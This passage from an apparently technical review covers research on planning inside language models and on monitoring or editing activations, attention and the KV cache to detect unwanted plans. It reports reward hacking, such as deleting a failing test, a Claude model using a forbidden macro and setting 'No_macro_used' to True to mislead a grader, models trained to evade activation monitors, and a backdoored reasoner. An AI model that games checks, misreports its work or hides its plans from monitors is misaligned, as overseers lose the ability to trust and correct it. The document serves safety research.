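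(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) = 89%

of the steering effect. Across four couplets, the two heads recovered between 59% and 93%.

Throughout the second line, both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break. But they have much effect on the next word only at certain points, usually near the end of the second line. So their attention weights alone wouldn't show when the plan takes effect.

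In Gemma-3-27B, the model in which Ma and Rui found the five heads, Maar and colleagues also blocked attention to certain tokens. The model still rhymed well when they blocked either the last word or the line break, and did badly only when they blocked both. With the last word blocked, the model seems to have relied on the state it had formed at the line break. This helps with a doubt Ma and Rui raise about their own result, that the line-break state might influence the rhyme only when a researcher replaces it with a different one.

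Replacing the model's state at the line break usually redirects the rhyme, but the model can do without that state entirely because the information is available elsewhere. Finding a planning site therefore doesn't show that the model depends on it.

### Does the rest of the line lead up to the rhyme?

Choosing a rhyme early is more useful if the model then picks words that lead up to it. Maar and colleagues distinguish forward planning, in which an early state represents a later word, from backward planning, in which that state affects the words in between.

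The test for backward planning gave each model second lines it had written, with the first line and final word removed, and had it supply a new ending. If a line had been building up to "trick", the model should often choose a word that rhymes with it even without seeing "brick" in the first line. All 23 models in the study, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, produced the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to theirs, so steering had changed the words before the ending as well as the ending itself.

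Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found less planning of this kind in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, though they did find it in short phrases. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" before it writes the noun. In Qwen3-14B, features for "accountant" were already active at "is", and suppressing such features made the model less likely to choose "an" correctly. Smaller models could often work out an answer but did not adjust the grammar before it, so they wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

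On couplets, the larger Qwen3 models mostly retrieved the rhyme late. Near the end of the second line, features that track a poem's structure caused attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas they normally rhyme about 60% of the time. The substitution also changed the middle of the second line, but the new wording was no more likely to lead to the new rhyme than the old wording. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models plan forward but show little sign of backward planning.

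Differences between the tests probably explain part of this disagreement. Maar and colleagues tested the model with only the wording of the line to suggest an ending. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while they compared the two versions, so the model was still receiving the new rhyme directly, and they could have missed a weak influence from the wording.

The build-up may also be very short. In one of Maar and colleagues' examples, steering turned "where true joy will sing" into "bathed in a golden light". The words "in a golden" already make "light" likely, so the model needs to plan only a few words ahead. In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features that could do this, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

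### How much depends on the definition?

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, offer a stricter formal definition. A feature at an earlier token counts as planning for a later token only if it meets two conditions:

1. The later token is among those that the feature most directly promotes.
2. Suppressing the feature changes the next token and at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

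They exclude cases where the later token already appears in the prompt, since the model might just be copying it, and cases where suppression produces nonsense.

By this definition, Gemma-2-2B didn't plan when given Haiku's carrot couplet. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last word. In 60 simple programming tasks that the model could solve, the researchers found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and reached neither conclusion about the rest. One of the tasks that showed planning was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which requires writing the index 1 at the end of the sorting instruction. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that leads to that instruction. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the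 program failed.

They also found that the version of Gemma-2-2B without instruction training planned towards a minus sign that belonged to an incorrect formula. When they suppressed the features for the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula. This is a single harmless case, but it comes close to finding an unwanted plan and removing it.

The couplet results look less contradictory when set beside what each test required:

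| Work | What counts as evidence | Result on couplets |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui, probing | A probe reads the coming rhyme better at the line break than at later tokens | Found in all Gemma-3 models and the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 |
| Ma and Rui, patching | Replacing the state at the line break changes the rhyme | Found only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Maar and colleagues | Steering changes the rhyme and the words leading to it | Found in all 23 models, usually by steering the last word |
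| Hanna and Ameisen | A state causes a later word and wording that prepares for it | Only the first part clearly found in larger Qwen3 models |
| Nainani and colleagues | A feature promotes one specific later token and affects the tokens before it | Not found in Gemma-2-2B on the carrot couplet |

Maar and colleagues' main test requires only that a model has planned a rhyming sound, while Nainani and colleagues' test requires that it has chosen a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer models between "night" and "light", they could shift the probability of the intended word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. Steering between rhyming sounds worked much better. A model could therefore plan a sound without choosing a word, and would pass the first test but fail the second.

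Another difference is how to treat the last word of the first line. Steering at that word worked in every model that Maar and colleagues tested. But the model's state there contains the word it has to rhyme with, so changing that state may only change which word the model later retrieves, which would be memory of the prompt. A state at the line break that represents "rabbit" is better evidence of a plan, because the prompt never mentions that word.

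Definitions can't explain all the differences, however. Ma and Rui applied the same patching test to every model and found a clear effect at the line break in only one. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Llama-3.1-70B lacks the effect, while Maar and colleagues could steer the much smaller Gemma-2-9B at the line break. Tokenization alone doesn't explain it either. Gemma-3 models process the comma and line break as separate tokens, whereas Qwen3 and Llama-3 combine them, but the smaller Gemma-3 models show no effect. Some other difference in architecture or training must be responsible, and neither group has identified it.

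### How far ahead do plans reach?

Rhymes test planning over a single line. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to measure the planning horizon, meaning how far ahead a model's states contain information about its later output. They trained small models on artificial tasks and compressed each model's internal states for the whole prompt into one of a fixed set of codes. They did the same for the final-layer state that determines each generated token, and calculated the mutual information between the two codes:

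I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over every pair of codes and gives the mutual information, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. If each code has two equally likely values, the mutual information is one bit when the codes always match and zero when they are unrelated.

When the models continued sentences from an artificial grammar, this measure fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. On a task that required finding a path through a network, it stayed high for later steps. On short paths, the prompt states contained more information about the second intermediate stop than the first, as if the model were working backwards from the destination. They also contained more information about a second valid path that the model didn't choose than about a decoy path, by a ratio of 7.6 for short paths and 1.45 for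 longer ones in models with ordinary next-token training.

The horizon therefore depends on the task. But the measure is a correlation, and the researchers don't treat it as a direct measure of planning.

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used probes on whole reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained to reason. They tested 12 kinds of problem, including a version of parity, the odd-or-even counting task described earlier. On parity, the probes' accuracy in predicting the answer started at chance (50%), stayed near 50% while the model counted, and exceeded 90% after it had counted the last digit. On easier questions, early states contained a rough indication of the answer, which the researchers attribute to pattern matching.

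Training may extend this horizon. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) describes a training method that lets a model look further ahead before it commits to its next reasoning step.

The counting result is reassuring about one kind of hidden reasoning, because the model needed its written steps to reach the answer. It is less informative about simple decisions like the coding agent's, which the model could make as soon as it learned that the test was failing.

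### From a rhyme to a goal

An agent pursuing a goal might write thousands of tokens before the decisive action, while a rhyme comes only about eight tokens after the line break. The KV cache can keep an early state available for that long. But a goal has to influence many separate decisions, some of which depend on test results or error messages the agent hasn't seen yet, whereas a planned rhyme has to influence only one word and perhaps a few before it.

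The model may not store such a goal in one place. The Qwen3 models rhymed by returning to the first line when they needed a rhyme. An agent could likewise reread its instructions at each decision and make the same unwanted choice every time. A researcher would then have no single early state to find or replace, even though the agent behaved consistently.

Researchers also know what to look for in a couplet, and the end of the first line is an obvious place to search. But nothing marks the token at which the coding agent decides to delete the test. Nainani and colleagues used tools that provide about 16,000 features for each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, so a 100-token prompt gives roughly 42 million combinations of layer, feature and token. They narrowed these down by starting from the finished output and looking for features linked to words that appeared later in it. A developer who wants to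 stop a plan before the model acts doesn't have that output yet.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that when no single word reveals a hidden goal, researchers could trace it back from a broader behaviour, such as making a particular recommendation. The researchers would first need to find an internal direction that represents that behaviour.

Training may also affect how much a model plans. During pretraining, the model always receives the correct preceding text, so it rarely faces the results of its own poor planning. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that reinforcement learning could encourage more planning, because the model has to continue from what it wrote itself. Developers train reasoning models this way, so experiments on rhymes could underestimate how much those models plan. Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex planning in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, but planning increased with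 size, and today's leading models are far more capable.

Even a complete account of how a model plans rhymes might not explain how it makes other plans. In Gemma-2-9B, the two heads that carried the rhyme contributed little when the model planned the answer to a question. A head in layer 39 seemed to matter more for that task. Hanna and Ameisen also found that Qwen3 uses separate mechanisms for different tasks, and they think models learn these mechanisms piecemeal. A developer would probably have to find the relevant heads again for each kind of plan.

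## Can a monitor detect an unwanted plan from these internal signals?

A monitor needs an internal signal that differs between runs in which the model is about to do something unwanted and runs in which it isn't. For the coding agent, this signal could be a pattern in the states at "let me open the test file" that appears only when the agent goes on to delete the test. The monitor may not need to find the heads or positions that carry the plan.

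Developers can look for signs of an unwanted plan in attention weights, the KV cache, the residual stream, or text that another model generates from the residual stream. Of these, only attention weights directly record which earlier positions a later position draws on.

| What the monitor reads | What it observes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Which earlier tokens a head reads | What the head takes from them, and whether that affects the output |
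| Cached keys and values | Content that later tokens could read | Whether any head reads it |
| Residual-stream activations | Content at one token and layer | Where it came from, and whether the model uses it |
| Activations translated into text | The same content, in words | The same, and whether the description is accurate |

None of the work reviewed here uses attention heads or cached keys and values to detect deception or a planted goal. The one monitor that reads the cache estimates only whether an answer is correct and how hard a question is.

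### Predicting errors and difficulty from the cache

Inference software already keeps the KV cache in memory, so a monitor can read it without storing anything extra. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Speedup*, first used it to estimate whether a model had solved a problem correctly. For each token, they averaged the cached values over all layers to get a single vector, e. They then measured how far, and through what angle, this vector moved from each token to the next:

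score = average over tokens t of [α × distance(eₜ, eₜ₊₁) + β × angle(eₜ, eₜ₊₁)]

Here α and β are weights. A second version treats the distance and angle as the two parts of a complex number. Neither version needs a trained classifier.

Researchers often report a monitor's accuracy as its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. With Qwen2-7B, the better version scored 0.84 on MATH and 0.89 on TheoremQA, a set of questions that require mathematical and scientific theorems. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.64 and 0.75. Even at 0.84, a threshold that accepted 95% of the correct solutions would also have accepted about 45% of the wrong ones.

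The results from Xing and colleagues are weak evidence that the cache reveals more about correctness than the output probabilities do. They report that ranking Qwen2-7B's solutions by the model's own token probabilities scored only 0.12 on MATH and 0.05 on TheoremQA. Scores that far below 0.5 mean that the method consistently ranked wrong solutions above correct ones. Reversing the ranking would give 0.88 and 0.95, which is better than the cache did on either test. For Llama-3.1-8B, the cache clearly beat the simpler signals on TheoremQA but barely beat them on MATH.

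Xing and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict a question's difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 100, from the averaged keys and values of the prompt. A training question got 0 if the model could answer it correctly and briefly without a reasoning trace, 25 if the model could answer it correctly without a trace but only at length, 75 if the model needed the trace, and 100 if it failed with or without it. Software then used the predicted score to switch the trace on or off. One version decided once, before the model wrote anything, and another kept checking as the model wrote.

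They tested both on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| When the model reasons | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 56.8% | 616 |
| Always | 61.0% | 4,150 |
| One decision from the cache | 60.4% | 3,963 |
| Repeated checks of the cache | 57.8% | 727 |

Repeated checks cut token use by a factor of 5.7, mostly because the model rarely reasoned at all. A useful difficulty score should beat turning reasoning on at random. Turning it on for a random 95% of questions would have used about as many tokens as the single decision and scored about 60.8%, slightly more than the cache achieved. Repeated checks beat the equivalent random choice by about one point for Qwen3-8B and 2.5 points for a distilled DeepSeek model, which are small differences on 500 questions.

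Averaging may explain some of this weakness. Xing and colleagues averaged the cache over tokens, heads and layers and used the result to sort tweets by topic with 37% accuracy, compared with 71% for a model built to represent text. Averaging mixes information that different heads would read from different positions. The passcode probe described earlier read the states at particular summary tokens and recovered specific digits, so a more selective cache monitor could probably do better, though it would still need examples of the plan it was meant to detect.

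### Detecting reward hacking as the model writes

Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a scoring rule instead of doing the task, as the coding agent does when it deletes the failing test. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tried to detect it from the residual stream during generation. They fine-tuned Falcon, Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mixtures of ordinary instructions and reward hacks from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that game the scoring of everyday tasks.

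Their monitor works in four steps:

1. It records the residual stream at every token in the last four layers.
2. A sparse autoencoder, which is a network that re-expresses a state as a combination of a few features, converts each recorded state.
3. A linear classifier for each layer estimates the probability that the state came from a model trained only on hacks, as opposed to one trained only on ordinary instructions.
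4. The monitor averages these probabilities over tokens and layers, and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

The researchers trained the monitor only on those two extreme models, then tested it on models trained on mixtures. They used GPT-4o to label which responses were hacks and scored the monitor against those labels. The table gives the F1 scores for direct answers without a trace. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks that the monitor catches, and a perfect score is 1.

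| Share of hacks in the training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

On the models trained only on ordinary instructions, the monitor and GPT-4o agreed completely.

It isn't clear what the monitor detects, despite these high scores. In its training data, every state from the hacking model was labelled as hacking, whatever the model was writing at the time. The classifiers may have learned to recognise the effects of a particular kind of fine-tuning, without distinguishing a response that hacks from one that doesn't. A high F1 doesn't rule this out when hacks are common. If 80% of a model's responses were hacks, a monitor that flagged every response would have an F1 of 0.89. The monitor's average probability also rose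 with the share of hacks in the training data, but this would be expected under either explanation.

When the models wrote reasoning traces of 64 to 512 tokens, the timing of the signal differed between model families. In Llama it was strongest early in the trace and then declined, while in Qwen it grew towards the end. In Falcon it came late for models trained on few hacks and was spread more evenly across the trace for the others. A developer who wanted to interrupt a response would therefore have to calibrate the monitor separately for each family, and might get little warning with Qwen.

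The signal was also higher in the Llama and Falcon models trained on 5% or 10% hacks when they wrote a trace than when they answered directly. Wilhelm and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning can amplify a tendency to hack, though they call the evidence correlational.

### Answers and motives that appear before the text

A monitor that reads internal states could give a warning before the text reveals anything. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured this for final answers in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, probes could read the final answer far earlier than a monitor of the trace could identify it, and the models kept writing without revealing it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the traces looked more like genuine reasoning.

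Boppana and colleagues then ended the trace once the probe was confident. This saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy, so much of the writing on easy questions probably made little difference to the answer. But the traces weren't just for show, since backtracking and moments of apparent insight occurred almost only in responses where the probes showed a large change in the predicted answer.

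A probe that can read an answer hasn't necessarily found a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates the answer a model will eventually give from the words it is about to write. A probe may give the same reading when a model is about to discuss option B as when it has chosen B. The rhyme experiments raised a related problem, since some models held a readable plan at the line break that didn't drive the output. A state that only predicts the output may be enough for an alarm, but stopping the plan by changing that state requires the state to be a cause of the output.

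Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used probes to detect a model's motive rather than its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring one option. Sometimes a model switched to the hinted option and wrote a trace that justified it without mentioning the hint. Probes applied before the model wrote the trace predicted this behaviour as well as a language model that read the whole trace, and probes applied after the trace did better than that language model.

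This is closer to an unwanted plan, because the trace conceals what influenced the answer. But a probe that works before the trace begins may be detecting a general susceptibility to hints. A model that is unsure of its answer is probably more likely to follow a hint, so a probe could detect the uncertainty without detecting any intention to rationalise. Such a probe could still help a developer decide which responses to examine.

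### Monitoring models that reason without words

Internal monitors are most needed for latent reasoning, which leaves no written steps to read. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared monitors for written and latent reasoning. It tested only versions of Llama-3.2-1B (about one billion parameters), so the results may not hold for much larger models.

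The target was reliance on a hint. They gave a model each question twice, once with an added sentence such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". They labelled a response as hint-reliant under this rule:

label = 1 if (answer with hint ≠ answer without hint) and (answer with hint = hinted answer), otherwise 0

The monitor received only the response to the question with the hint. Every hint gave the correct answer, which made the task harder. With a wrong hint, the monitor could check whether the model's answer matched it, because the model would rarely have made the same mistake without the hint. When the hint is correct, a match could also mean that the model solved the problem itself.

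Not all the models naturally relied on hints. Giving one latent model the correct hint lowered its accuracy on school mathematics from 55.5% to 30.7%. Ferreira and colleagues therefore fine-tuned all the models to use hints, and each then scored above 93% when given one. As a result, the monitors were tested on a habit that the researchers had trained into the models, and such a habit may be easier or harder to detect than one that arises on its own.

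The most consistent monitor was a probe on the residual stream at the tokens of the final answer, with learned weights for each token and layer. Monitors that read text did about as well on mathematics when the model wrote out its reasoning, because reliance on the hint usually left a visible contradiction. In 79% of hint-reliant responses, the answer disagreed with the last calculation in the trace, compared with 4% of the others. A model can easily write a plausible argument for almost any answer to a common-sense question, and only 26% of hint-reliant traces on these questions did not mention the chosen option, compared with 7% of the others.

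To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the reasoning in hint-reliant responses to the common-sense questions with reasoning from unrelated ones. This forced a mismatch, and a text monitor's average AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82. The probe on the answer didn't depend on a contradiction in the text and could be applied to every type of model, including those with no written trace.

They then tested the monitors on new datasets without retraining them. The table gives the probe's AUROC on the new data, with the change from the original data in brackets.

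| How the model reasons | Mathematics | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| No intermediate reasoning | 0.90 (−0.01) | 0.88 (−0.06) |
| Written trace | 0.91 (0.00) | 0.76 (−0.05) |
| Latent, CODI method | 0.87 (−0.03) | 0.74 (−0.17) |
| Latent, SIM-CoT method | 0.85 (−0.05) | 0.53 (−0.25) |

The mathematics results carried over well, but on common-sense questions the probe for SIM-CoT did little better than guessing. This is surprising because SIM-CoT trains each latent state to correspond to a particular written step, so it should have been easier to monitor than CODI, which supervises these states less directly.

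Translating the latent states back into text had mixed results too. On mathematics, a monitor that read the tokens suggested by the logit lens did as well as one that read an ordinary written trace. SIM-CoT's decoder turns each latent state into a written step, but on common-sense questions it kept producing the same pattern, beginning with the word "People".

The best probe also has a practical drawback, because it reads the answer itself. In an agent, that would mean reading the tokens that carry out an action, which leaves little time to intervene. Probes restricted to the intermediate reasoning could still detect some reliance on hints, but their results on common-sense questions were generally weaker. When the model wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, reading that text mostly worked better than probing.

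Ferreira and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ramjee on a latent reasoning model with a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Probes on the model's latent states detected misaligned reasoning even when its output looked aligned. This backdoor is closer to the coding agent's hidden plan than a hint about arithmetic is, although the researchers knew which behaviour they were looking for.

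A written trace can also become unreadable if a model encodes it. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) describes a simple probe for this case. The researchers looked for mentions of the astronaut Sally Ride in encoded reasoning. They took the model's internal state at the end of her name in plain text, subtracted the states for random words, and measured how closely the states in the encoded trace matched the result. The match was strongest near encoded mentions of her name, because the middle layers represented encoded and ordinary text in similar ways. An internal monitor may therefore keep working when the model changes how it writes, if the underlying concepts stay the same.

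### Translating activations into text

Unlike probes, natural language autoencoders don't need examples of what they are meant to find. These tools, which were used in the experiment that changed a planned "rabbit" to "mouse", are trained to write descriptions of the model's internal state from which a second copy of the model can accurately rebuild that state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the trained autoencoders accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the states.

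One example that resembles an unwanted plan occurred during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Its instructions prohibited macros in a script, but the model used one anyway and defined a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The generated descriptions referred to a presumed grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it, while the model's written output contained none of this reasoning. A careful reader could have spotted the macro and the false statement in the script, but the descriptions also provided a likely motive.

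In another case, the researchers used the tool to investigate routing. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to calculate a sum with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the code tool and later attended back to that stored result.

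To check this, the researchers built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. It showed that Opus attended to both its earlier calculation and the tool's result, but more strongly to the calculation. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where Opus gave the answer. The researchers therefore think Opus registered the discrepancy at that token and hadn't planned to deceive the user.

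This combination of methods traced an unreported influence back to an earlier position, which a probe on the final answer couldn't have done. However, it was used to investigate a response that already looked odd, not to monitor every response. Attribution graphs may also take considerably more compute than generating descriptions.

The descriptions often contain false details. In tests on ordinary text, the tool might correctly report that a passage was about Korean historical records but name a source that the passage never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers can check these claims by comparing them with the text, but they can't check a claim about the model's motives that way.

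Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of one such claim, that a model suspects it is being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript, generated a description at each token, and counted the transcript as showing suspicion if any description referred to a test. The descriptions indicated suspicion more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often after the researchers made an evaluation more realistic. This held even where Opus almost never wrote about being tested. The tool therefore probably detects something related to suspicion, but these results don't establish that any individual description is right.

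In another test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Agents with access to these descriptions found the root cause more effectively than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had caused the problem. However, the agents had time to follow up leads, while a production monitor has to judge each response as it comes.

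Other tools produce lists of words instead of sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which applies one linear transformation per layer to reveal concepts that the model represents before its final layer. It revealed intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. The researchers present this as preliminary work. Like the logit lens, it could require much less computation than having a language model write a description, but a list of words may not show whether the model intends to delete a test or is merely thinking about deletion.

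Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words among the current priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey says monitors that inspect activations have become more urgent because models may do more of their thinking without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without a written trace. The UK AI Security Institute is cautious about monitoring in general, and its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new, with poorly understood limits.

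### How many alarms would be real?

Most of these tests contain plenty of examples of the behaviour that the monitor is looking for. In ordinary use, unwanted plans should be rare, which greatly changes what an alarm means. Suppose that one trace in 10,000 contains such a plan. A monitor catches 90% of the bad traces and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. Out of a million traces:

| | Traces | Alarms |
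|---|---|---|
| With an unwanted plan | 100 | 90 |
| Without one | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%. A developer can't tell from an AUROC whether a monitor can do that, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would produce far too many alarms.

Checking more tokens causes more false alarms if one suspicious description is enough to trigger an alarm. If a transcript has 50 descriptions, each with an independent 1% chance of wrongly looking suspicious, about 40% of innocent transcripts would trigger an alarm. Errors at nearby tokens are probably correlated, so the real figure should be lower. A developer could require several descriptions to agree, since recurring claims are more reliable, but might then miss a plan that shows up at only one or two tokens.

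These calculations also assume that the model does nothing to avoid detection. *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can be trained to hide from activation monitors, including monitors they did not encounter during that training.

A second check could remove most of the false alarms. If another monitor had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 81 of the 90 real alarms and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so 45% of the remaining alarms would be real. But two probes on the same internal states would probably share many errors, and a monitor that reads the trace would tend to miss a plan that the model never wrote down. Masking or patching the suspicious states would be a more independent check. This requires rerunning the model, but only on the flagged traces, which are about 1% of the total.

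## Can editing the cache or the attention heads change later reasoning?

When a monitor flags suspicious states in a coding agent's run, the developer can stop the run, or edit those states and let the agent continue. The developer could edit the stored keys and values, the weights that attention heads give to earlier tokens, the heads' outputs, or the residual stream, and each kind of edit can change what the model writes later. However, most experiments have changed style, length or accuracy, and only a few have tried to remove something unwanted.

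### Editing the cache once

Belitsky and colleagues developed cache steering to make small models reason step by step without asking them to. It works as follows:

1. They write pairs of prompts. Both prompts contain solved examples followed by a question, but only the positive prompt's examples include reasoning.
2. They run every prompt through the model and record the keys and values at the last token, in every layer.
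3. They subtract the negative prompt's states from the positive prompt's and average over all N pairs, separately for keys and values: S = (1/N) Σ (positive − negative).
4. When a new question arrives, the model processes it as usual. The software then adds the averages to the cached states of the last prompt token, once:

K* = K + cᵏSᵏ  and  V* = V + cᵛSᵛ

The coefficients cᵏ and cᵛ set the strength. Every later token can attend to the edited entry, and the software doesn't intervene again.

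The tests covered six models, with 360 million to 8 billion parameters, and four sets of questions. When the models always chose the most likely token, cache steering raised accuracy in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and question set. All six models improved on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by between 0.9 and 5 percentage points, but two got worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the models sampled their tokens instead, five got worse on GSM8K, though by less than a percentage point. The clearest effect was on the length of answers, which grew from an average of 156 tokens to 297 for Llama-3.1-8B.

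Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt worked about as well as cache steering, which did better in only 13 of the 24 combinations. On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the two methods tied on GPQA-Diamond, but on a subset of MATH, cache steering raised accuracy from 66% to 74%, while the instruction lowered it to 63%.

The more common method, activation steering, adds a vector to the residual stream at every new token. The layers above process each altered state, and later tokens attend to the results, so small changes can build up until the text becomes incoherent. A cached state passes through no further layers, which makes a single edit easier to control. Cache steering beat activation steering in 19 of the 24 combinations. It also added almost no time, taking about 10 milliseconds per token compared with 15 for activation steering.

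The effect of a single edit may not last, however. The steered answers averaged 225 to 329 tokens, depending on the model, but an agent may write thousands of tokens before it acts. By then, the edited entry is one of thousands that an attention head can attend to.

### Why keys are more fragile than values

In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) tried a similar edit to make models write more careful code, with error handling and input checks. Editing keys and values together at full strength (a coefficient of 1) cut the share of outputs that were valid code, which the paper calls coherence, to 27%. Editing only the values at the same strength left it at 100%.

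One reason is how models represent position. Llama and Qwen models rotate each key by an angle that depends on the token's position, and rotate queries the same way. Values stay unrotated. If R stands for the rotation, W for the layer's learned weights and x for the state at position j,

kⱼ = Rⱼ W_K xⱼ  and  vⱼ = W_V xⱼ

The rotations make an attention score depend on how far apart two tokens are. But a difference between two keys computed at one position has the wrong rotation when it is added to a key at another position. If the two rotations differ by half a turn, the edit pushes the score in the opposite direction from the one intended. Each key contains many pairs of numbers that rotate at different speeds, so the edit can have the intended effect through some pairs and the opposite effect through others.

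Keys also determine where attention goes. In the earlier example with scores of 4, 1 and 0, the second token received 4.7% of the attention. If an edit to its key raises its score by 4, its share rises to 73% and the first token's falls from 94% to 27%. An edit to the second token's value doesn't change the attention weights, so only 4.7% of the change reaches the head's output. Belitsky and colleagues did edit keys successfully, but they used coefficients of at most 0.4 for keys and up to 10 for values.

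Value edits also have limits. Pustovit scored the models' code for 15 tasks from 0 to 9 by counting defensive patterns. The best edit raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.60 to 1.93, but showing the model examples in the prompt raised it to 3.67. When the edit was slightly stronger, only 20% of Qwen's outputs were valid code. Editing only the middle third of the layers produced the full gain in Qwen and about 80% of the full gain in Llama-3.1-8B, while editing the last third had almost no effect.

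In another test, Qwen answered factual questions from supplied documents while an edit made its style more formal. At edit strengths up to 0.7, accuracy stayed at about 73% and the style changed slightly. At a strength of 2, accuracy fell to 40.5%. An edit strong enough to change behaviour a lot can therefore damage the model's use of unrelated information in the same cache.

*Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the rotation problem by storing keys before the model rotates them. The method computes new cache entries from a written reminder and adds them at a few selected layers, leaving the existing entries unchanged. On university physics problems, a Qwen3 model scored 73.9% without help, 75.4% with the reminder in its prompt and 76.9% with the added entries. When used to change the model's tone partway through a conversation, the method matched the requested tone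 better than prompting did, but its replies got lower quality ratings (7.75 compared with 8.54).

Edits like these also mean that the text no longer determines the cache. Anyone who later regenerates the internal states from the transcript will get the unedited ones, so a developer who wants to audit the run has to log any edits to the cache.

### Changing what heads attend to

In *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) edited attention scores directly. The models had to chain together several numbered rules from a prompt, such as "Rule8: Rough things are blue". The researchers selected heads that mostly attended to the same token or copied a phrase, 7% to 20% of the total. In those heads, they strengthened attention from a rule's label to its own wording by adding the head's median score, and blocked attention from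 the label to other rules.

They did this only while the model read the prompt, so any effect on the later reasoning had to pass through the states the model cached then.

The gains were small. Qwen3-32B improved from 79.7% to 82.5% on ProofWriter, which is 17 more correct answers out of 600. OLMo-2-32B gained three points, or nine answers, on a set of 300 ordering puzzles. Phi-4 didn't improve on ProofWriter and lost 0.4 points on another set. Nguyen and colleagues also tried reweighting 30% to 40% of the heads, which sometimes helped more but risked disrupting the model.

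This method requires knowing which tokens should attend to which. The numbered rules provided that information, but nothing comparable exists for an agent that might be planning to delete a test.

### Steering backtracking and doubt

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, had GPT-4o label sentences in 500 reasoning traces from distilled DeepSeek models by behaviour, such as backtracking or expressing uncertainty. For each behaviour, they averaged the residual stream over the labelled sentences and the tokens just before them, then subtracted the overall average. Adding the resulting vector on 50 new tasks made the behaviour more common in all three models tested, and subtracting the vector made the behaviour rarer. They measured how much of the trace each behaviour took up, so the results don't show whether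 the reasoning got better or worse.

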